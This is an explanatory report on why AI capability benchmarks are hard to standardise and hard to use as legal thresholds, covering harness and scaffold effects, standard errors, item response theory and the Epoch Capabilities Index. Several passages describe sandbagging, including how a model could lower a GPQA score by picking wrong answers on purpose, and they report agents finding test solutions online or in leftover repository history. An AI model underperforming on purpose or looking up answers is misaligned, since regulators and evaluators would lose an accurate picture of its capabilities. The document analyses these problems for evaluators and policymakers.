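# Why AI capability benchmarks are hard to standardise, saturate quickly and can be gamed

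## What a capability benchmark measures and why regulators want one

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to measure what AI models can do, such as answer chemistry exam questions, solve competition mathematics problems or fix software faults. The name comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

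Developers use benchmarks to guide training and advertise their models, and customers use them to choose between products. Lawmakers need a way to decide which models are powerful enough to warrant oversight, and the EU AI Act already lists benchmarks among its criteria. It is doubtful that scores are reliable enough for this. A model's score changes with how the tester runs the test, different benchmarks have no common unit, the best models reach the top of most tests within a year or two, and developers can raise or lower their own scores when it benefits them.

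### From one question to a score

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be too hard for anyone relying only on a search engine. Testers usually run the 198-question "Diamond" subset. The *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, an open-source library of benchmark software, shows how the software presents a question from this subset to a model.

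The item concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let a physicist clearly tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts? The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, this width is nearly 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴, answer A, is large enough.

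Before the model sees the question, a harness, the software and settings that put the items to a model and score its answers, adds instructions. Here they tell the model to reply with the word "ANSWER", a colon and a letter from A to D. The harness then searches the reply for that letter, compares it with the key and records a 1 or a 0, with no physicist involved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. Under this rule, three models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing yields 25%. Epoch AI attributes these scores to badly formatted answers, so they reveal little about how well the models know physics.

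The score is the average of the marks. With xᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a test of n items gives

p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

When Inspect Evals ran the 198 questions in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.652, which is 129 right answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0.929, against 0.697 for human experts. Each figure came with a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score that rests on a limited number of items. For marks of 0 and 1 it is

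SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and for GPT-5.1 it works out at 0.034. Had the benchmark contained another 198 questions of the same kind, the score would typically have landed about three percentage points higher or lower. A launch announcement often prints p alone. The full record is much longer: Epoch AI keeps the prompt, the response and the mark for every question, and anyone who wants to know why a score is low has to go back to it.

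### A task that takes many steps

Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for testing whether a model can carry out a practical task. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that developers widely used after its release in August 2024, consists of 500 reported faults from 12 open-source Python projects. In one fault, from the website-building framework Django, the login routine queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. A human programmer fixed this with two lines that make the routine stop early.

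A model that attempts this item gets the fault report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It needs a scaffold to work on them, which is the part of the set-up that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a simple one. The model issues a command or edits a file, the scaffold carries this out and returns the output with a reminder of how much text the model may still read and write, and the cycle repeats. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history because it contains the human repair.

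OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of automated tests used for scoring. Tests in the first group fail on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second group already passed and must still pass, so that a model cannot fix the login routine by breaking something else. The model doesn't see any of the tests, and it scores 1 for a fault only if they all pass. As with GPQA, the overall score is the share of successes, in this case faults repaired.

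The tests are an imperfect substitute for the judgement of the people who maintain the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid four maintainers to review repairs that had passed. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these proposed changes (PRs) into the code. Agent tests are also harder to set up correctly, and their scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves them out of its best-practice guide to automated evaluation, partly because they raise extra questions about how to design the scaffold and configure the sealed-off computer on which the agent works.

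### Ability and compute

The usual alternative to testing a model is to measure its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed. A developer can calculate training compute without testing the model and can estimate it before training starts.

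Compared with a count of this sort, a benchmark is a qualitative criterion, because it concerns what the finished model can do, regardless of what went into it. The term is slightly confusing, since a benchmark also produces a number and other people use "qualitative" differently. Eriksson and colleagues call automated tests such as GPQA quantitative and reserve "qualitative" for tests in which people act as judges or interrogators. Alice Gatti, who helped write Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, told Tech Brew that once models ace it, researchers will need "more qualitative ways" of measuring ability, by which she meant something beyond exam questions.

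A model may perform well below its ability in a test. Testers try to close this gap through elicitation, which ranges from giving the model better instructions to giving it better tools. One strong method is fine-tuning, a usually short round of further training on examples of the task. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and they conclude that a thorough test should apply them.

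A score can also overstate ability if test items, or close variants, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and solutions before the exam. An uncontaminated benchmark can still be of little use if it is saturated, meaning that the best models all score near its ceiling and it no longer separates them.

### Why regulators are drawn to ability

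Lawmakers are interested in compute because using more of it in training tends to lower a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. None of these links is tight, as Heim and Koessler point out, so compute is a weaker indicator of risk than capability is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a very imperfect one. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of the three links is linear with a correlation of 0.8, and compute affects risk in no other way, then capability correlates with risk at 0.8 but compute only at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

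These links also change over time. As training methods improve, developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and a compute threshold that once captured the strongest models begins to miss some of them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a survey of the legal options, says the main advantage of a definition based on ability is that it does not become outdated in this way. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from 2026, adds that developers can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Two models that can do the same things may then fall under different rules. She wants the United States Congress to commission a definition that is based on ability and changes with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already uses such a definition, counting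 a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best.

AI risk is hard to measure directly because there is no long record of how AI systems fail. Aviation regulators have such records for aircraft, and they do something close to measuring risk when they set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, treats such thresholds as a workable compromise because they are closer to the hazard than compute and easier to measure than risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns, however, that a specialised system, such as one trained mostly on biological data, might be dangerous in its own field but do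 badly on general benchmarks. Benchmarks also can't be run until a model exists, which is late for any rule about how to train one.

### What a law needs from a test

Researchers can accept a rough measure because they can argue about it afterwards. Roughness is a bigger problem for a legal threshold, which divides models into those that trigger legal duties and those that don't, even though most risks rise gradually. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this mismatch as common to all kinds of thresholds. A benchmark used to set such a threshold has to meet three demands.

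The same model must get the same result whoever runs the test, because a developer has to know whether the duties apply to it and a regulator who disagrees has to be able to check. If the threshold were 70% on GPQA Diamond, a model with a true accuracy of 68% on such questions would reach it by luck more than one time in four on a random set of 198. Differences between testers' harnesses would add further variation. Compute can be measured fairly repeatably, and Heim and Koessler prefer easily measured quantities for this reason. For benchmarks, the American standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026.

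The result must also keep its meaning over time, since a statute may stay in force for a decade. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain level of ability, the same score must represent the same ability throughout that period, and contamination can prevent this. To cover only the leading group, they need a test on which the leaders' scores still differ, and saturation removes those differences. Replacing the old test with a harder one makes comparison difficult, because two models are comparable only if both have been tested on the same benchmark, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes, and often they have not.

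Finally, the tested party must not be able to choose the result. With a given training method, a developer can lower its compute figure only by training a weaker model, which gives the public some benefit. But it can lower a benchmark score without making the model any less capable. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reported in July 2026 that NIST had started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. This stops a model from learning the answers in advance, but it does not prevent wrong answers that lower the model's score.

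### Who wants a high score, and who a low one

A developer selling a model wants it to score high. Benchmark results appear in launch announcements "like report cards", as Tech Brew put it. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to do well on one benchmark, the ARC-AGI puzzles. Such spending may draw out ability that the model really has. Other ways of raising a score produce score inflation, a rise in the score without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure.

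If a law sets a threshold on a benchmark score, a developer whose model is just below it has reason to keep the score low. Crossing the threshold may bring risk assessments, incident reports and security requirements, all of which take time and money. The developer may therefore be tempted by strategic underperformance, also known as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores lower than it could.

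A model can lower its benchmark score much more easily than it can raise it. If it can answer 184 of the 198 GPQA questions, it can drop its score from 93% to 63% by picking a wrong letter on 60 of them. It will then look like a weaker model, because the harness records the same zero for ignorance, a refusal, a badly formatted reply and a deliberate mistake. A high score is therefore good evidence of an ability, unless contamination produced it, but a low score is poor evidence that the ability is missing. This is a problem when a test result is used to rule out a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* accordingly lists as a good practice checking whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal to engage or deliberate underperformance.

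If the law used the same benchmarks that help sell models, a developer that scored low to stay under a regulatory threshold would lose sales, so the commercial motive to score high could offset the motive to score low. This is plausible for coding or mathematics, but much less so for knowledge of pathogens, which no company advertises. Even for coding, it fails if a developer can announce a score from its best scaffold and send the regulator another from a plain one.

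## Why the same model gets different scores on the same benchmark

Two testers who want an accurate result can still get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The benchmark supplies the tasks and a way of marking them, but the tester decides how to present them to the model, and the company hosting the model makes other choices that the tester may never see. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines these choices stage by stage. Some now have little effect on the strongest models' scores, while others can change a score by ten points or more.

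### Prompt, temperature and attempts

GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, is among the easier benchmarks to run, but the four common programs that Epoch AI compared each use a different prompt. One prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step, and another includes an instruction to give only the letter of the answer.

The programs also differ in their default temperature, which ranges from 0 to 1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature T controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model picks answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time at T = 1, it picks A 69% of the time at T = 0.5, and that share approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

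Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences are not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Prompts can still matter. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests advanced models, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer supplies. In 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes that settings explain the gap but could not say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

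Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a test fully repeatable, because the host's computers process requests in batches and this alone can change an answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The paper warns that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

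A tester can reduce this noise by giving the model several attempts at each item and averaging the results. Another common rule, pass@k, counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and this measures something different. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that always solves the same 70% of items and always fails the rest has the same average score, 70%, as a model with a 70% chance of solving each item. If each model gets four attempts per item and one success is enough, the first still scores 70%, but the second scores 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that agents frequently succeed and fail at the same task under identical conditions. Evaluators therefore have to report the number of attempts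 alongside the score.

### Scaffold, tools and budget

On tasks with many steps, the scaffold has a much larger effect than the prompt. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold can move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A scaffold brings its own prompts and sampling settings, and it determines which tools the model has for reading, editing and running code. For this reason, the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, lists each model with its agent software, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page.

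Even the interface through which the scaffold sends requests can affect the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test. OpenAI reports that using its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

Some tools let a model find the answer instead of working it out. When CAISI checked records of agents attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found that GPT-5 had got the solution from the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. A model can also find answers offline if the tester sets up the environment carelessly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how a fairly small model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test computer still held the project's later history, and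 the model read the fixes there.

A tester must also decide how much text a model may process on each task. CAISI (2026) allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, and a million on two other agent tests, when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and lists the token budget, the scaffold and the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) as likely causes.

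The test computer's memory and processing power can also shift a score by more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources, scores at the most and least generous levels were 6 points apart, as ZenML reports in its summary of the work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the model's ability. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before, so the resource limit was affecting the test's difficulty.

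### Hosts, failed runs and scoring

When a model's weights are public, companies other than its developer can host it, and testers often rent access from them. Epoch AI ran the GPQA Diamond questions on several such models through different hosts. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on two hosts and below 40% on two others, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, and some returned empty answers or cut them off early. One host did not correctly pass on the setting for how much gpt-oss reasons before it answers, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Such faults affect new models most, but testers are keenest to test a model right after its release.

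The low scores for GLM-4.6 also depend on how Epoch AI counted failures. In this experiment, it retried a failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the retries also failed. Under that rule, a model that would otherwise score 80% scores 40% if requests for half of the questions keep failing. For its public benchmarking hub, Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before it reports a score.

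Testers sometimes leave out items they can't run. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Marking also adds some variation. A second language model often marks free-form answers, and in tau-bench a second model plays the customer. Epoch AI says the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect. Testers can combine the same marks in different ways. For example, CAISI averages ARC-AGI-2 puzzle scores across tasks, which is not the benchmark's official method.

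### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's investigation into the poor results of its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

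The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

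ARC Prize used two harnesses when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes each model selects. The best score was 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The higher score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

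The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but this hardly affects the comparison. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. Effort made far more difference on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gave the 99.9%. Press coverage then set this figure beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The software developer Simon Willison listed further launch figures, one of which counted success within four attempts. Put together with their conditions, the figures look like this:

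| Model and test | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, high effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness, maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 99.2% | Success within four attempts |

Astra's lead over Sol is very large on the same harness, at 55 points, but it was 92 points in the press comparison. The SRE-Bench score is also hard to compare with a single-attempt result. A model that scores 99.2% within four independent attempts could average as low as 70% on a single attempt, according to the pass@k formula.

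### How large a difference has to be

Some score differences are too small to distinguish from chance, whatever the settings. The standard error of a 70% score on 500 items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. When comparing two models with scores near 70%, both scores contain chance error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points. At 95% confidence, the difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or about 5.7 points. Smaller tests require larger differences. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists only 66 tasks, and with one run per task, two models near 70% would have to differ by almost 16 points.

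CAISI reports these errors next to its scores. On 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.6 ± 2.8, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 ± 1.5, and its lead of nearly 12 points over GLM-5.2 is far too large to be chance. But if different testers had produced those scores, a difference in scaffolds could account for most or all of the lead, since changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These shifts are two to three times the 5.7-point gap needed to rule out chance.

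A tester can reduce chance error by adding items. With 50,000 items instead of 500, the standard error for a score of 70% falls to 0.2 points. Adding items doesn't reduce the effect of the scaffold, because the model uses the same scaffold on every item. An error bar calculated from the formula therefore leaves out the scaffold's effect, which may be the largest source of uncertainty when scores come from different testers.

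The figure of 5.7 points is also correct only if the two models' results are independent. In practice both models usually attempt the same items, and a tester who records the result for each item can detect smaller differences. Suppose that on 500 items model A solves 40 that model B misses, and B solves 20 that A misses. A leads by 4 points, and the standard error of this lead is √(60 − 20²/500) / 500, or about 1.5 points, so a lead of 3 points would be significant. In its report AI 800-3, NIST developed more elaborate statistical methods that also use item-level results, and tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. These methods estimate how difficult each item is and separate the sources of variation in a score.

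### One fixed protocol or maximum elicitation

The obvious remedy is to make every tester use the same prompt, scaffold, budget and scoring rule. ARC Prize keeps a Standard harness for this purpose, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that a tester who customises the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. A fixed protocol also lets a regulator repeat a developer's run, although scores still vary by chance.

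OpenAI objects that a generic harness can test a model in a setup nobody uses. The company trained GPT-5.6 Sol to keep its reasoning throughout a task, and its products work that way. OpenAI benefits from settings that raise its models' scores, and it recommends its own interface to anyone comparing models. But ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra, which supports the objection. For a law concerned with what people can do with a model, 62.7% would seriously underestimate Astra's performance on these games.

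The alternative is maximum elicitation, in which the tester looks for the prompt, tools and settings that bring out the most ability in each model. This is closer to what a regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs to know, but the scores are harder to compare because they also depend on the tester's skill, time and budget. Testers can never be sure they have found the best set-up, so a score is only a lower limit on the model's ability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after two settings were changed to ones its developer already used in its products.

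Elicitation also uses up test items. If a tester tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, part of the gain is luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), suggests looking closely at two to five items first, tuning the set-up on 70–80% of the items and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. A 500-item benchmark then leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, and the standard error for a score of 70% rises from 2 percentage points to about 4. Larger benchmarks avoid some of this loss of precision because the tuning set only needs to reach a certain size.

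### What the official protocols prescribe

NAAIMES resolves part of the dispute by making the choice of prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. Testers should always score answers in the same way. They should keep a prompt constant if they want to know how well it works on different models, but if they want to find out what a model is capable of, they should adapt the set-up to the model and record every change.

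NIST published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to the Princeton University comment, the draft's principles for designing a protocol are comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control and performance optimisation. Comparability and performance optimisation can conflict. The draft also says testers should document their settings, and it treats the number of attempts per item as a trade-off between cost and certainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and identifies internet access as a particularly consequential choice.

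In its own tests, CAISI combines the two approaches. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it kept the scaffold and token budgets fixed to make the results comparable, but used the developer's recommended temperature, system prompt and maximum reasoning setting. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, which avoids the faults of commercial hosts. It then reproduced the developer's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test to check for errors. For comparison, it tested versions of American models without some of their safeguards, because refusals would have lowered their scores.

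A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, moves further from a single protocol by giving organisations a method for building their own evaluations, in place of what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". The draft was open for comment until 6 October 2026. Its approach suits a company choosing a model for a particular job. NAAIMES notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but either kind of harness can produce a reproducible score. A regulator with a 70% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would have to decide in advance whether to count Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

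## Why scores from different benchmarks share no common scale

Even if every tester used the same harness, budget and scoring rule, a score of 70% on one mathematics benchmark would not mean the same as 70% on another. GSM8K consists of word problems that schoolchildren can solve, the OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition for secondary-school students, and FrontierMath contains problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard even for specialists. A model that calculates carefully but knows little advanced theory will do well on GSM8K and badly on FrontierMath. A leaderboard may list all three under "mathematics", so a reader who sees only that heading and the score can't tell what the model can do.

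### What a test's name leaves open

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique by Raji and colleagues, researchers take a benchmark to represent certain tasks or abilities. Anyone can inspect a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule, but its link to an ability is an assumption that needs evidence.

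Eriksson and colleagues started their review from this critique. They followed its references and the later works that cite it, did the same for each relevant article they found, and collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about the faults of benchmarks. More than half appeared in 2023 or later. Because this method finds critics through other critics, and the team left out most papers that introduce new benchmarks, the review is a good guide to the kinds of fault that exist but can't show how common they are.

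Weak construct validity is one of the nine groups of problems the review describes. Often nobody has said clearly what the test should measure. Blodgett and colleagues, whom the review cites, examined four benchmarks for fairness in language models and found that contested ideas such as "stereotype" had no definition. Without a definition, nobody can check whether a test succeeds.

Even when a skill is clearly defined and right answers are counted correctly, the score may measure something else. In one case from the review, a model appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. Without the images that showed drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

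Professional exams raise a similar difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor, also cited in the review, object that such exams overemphasise what language models are good at, and that a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions all day. A person who passes a bar exam has usually picked up other skills that the profession relies on, but a model may have the knowledge without those skills. Benchmarks can also miss important tasks. Blagec and colleagues compared clinical benchmarks with what doctors wanted from AI and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks.

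Tests with different names can also measure much the same thing. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with models' general capabilities, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. But the finding also suggests that much of what separates models on one test separates them on others, so there is some hope for a common scale.

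### Why ten points are worth more on some tests

Two tests of exactly the same skill can still differ in difficulty. Educational testing has a standard way of handling this, called item response theory, which relates a score to the ability of the person taking the test. In its simplest useful form for AI benchmarks, the expected score P is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the test's difficulty and a its slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 0% for much weaker models and towards 100% for much stronger ones.

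If two tests both have a slope of 1, but one is easy (b = −2) and the other is harder (b = 0.5), a model whose ability rises from 0 to 1 goes from 88% to 95% on the easy test and from 38% to 62% on the harder one. The same improvement adds 7 points on the easy test and almost 25 on the harder one, so someone who saw only the easy test's scores might conclude that progress was slowing down.

The formula also shows how to undo this distortion. Rearranged, it becomes

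ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The odds rise from about 7:1 to about 20:1 on the easy test, and from 0.6:1 to about 1.6:1 on the harder one. Both have grown by a factor of 2.7, so the two gains are equal on this scale.

Tests can also differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's capability scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

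| Model's ability on Epoch AI's scale | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The weaker model scores higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and the stronger model does the reverse. Near the middle of the curve, a ten-point gain takes about five units of ability on WeirdML and two on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 units on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The curve is shallow when a test's tasks range from very easy to very hard, and steep when they are all about equally hard. The gain in ability that ten points represent therefore depends partly on which tasks the designer chose.

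### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the logistic formula to put many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) on one scale. The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

The input is a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a score wherever someone has run the test. The paper's table covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but held only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. Epoch AI had run some of the tests itself in a consistent way. Other scores came from outside sources, which generally use different scaffolds for different models, so differences in set-up also affect the index. The fit does not use the models' release dates or training compute.

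A computer program takes a few seconds to estimate 255 numbers from these scores: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, calculates the scores the formula predicts and compares them with the real ones. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise the sum of the squared differences plus a mild penalty for extreme values.

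The method works only if enough models have taken more than one test. Suppose model X solves half of test A and model Y solves half of test B. These scores don't show which model is stronger, because either test could be much harder than the other. Now suppose a third model, Z, scores 73% on A and 27% on B. If both slopes are 1, Z's ability is one unit above the difficulty of A and one unit below the difficulty of B. Test B is therefore two units harder than A, and Y is two units more capable than X, although the two have never taken the same test. In reality the slopes are also unknown, so linking a new test to an established scale requires at least two models with different scores on it, and in practice many more, because every score contains chance error.

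The paper accordingly dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI is now stricter and requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell how good a model is from scores near the floor or the ceiling. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The private and public data overlap so little that Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with the public index.

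Even with plenty of overlap, the scores fix only the relative positions of models and tests. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone must therefore choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did using the freezing and boiling points of water. The paper gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

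### How much one number can hold

Describing each model by a single ability is a simplification, as the paper notes, but it predicts scores fairly well. On average, the predictions account for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures measure how well the formula fits the data the researchers used to estimate its numbers, so its predictions would probably be somewhat worse on new tests.

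The errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests how well models handle images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper describes this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. An earlier analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. One is close to the general ability in the index, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", measures strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

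This matters most to a regulator when a model is unusually good at one dangerous thing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low overall value despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help to show such strengths. For example, a model with a value of 160 for mathematics may have only 155 overall. But each index again depends on which tests are counted as measuring its field.

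The choice of tests also determines how much each skill counts. Since the paper's method uses one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions without adding any information. The paper's own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An index of this kind solves the problem that ten points are worth more on some tests than on others, but it can't repair weak construct validity, because it is calculated only from models' scores on the tests that people chose to build.

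### Why past scores move

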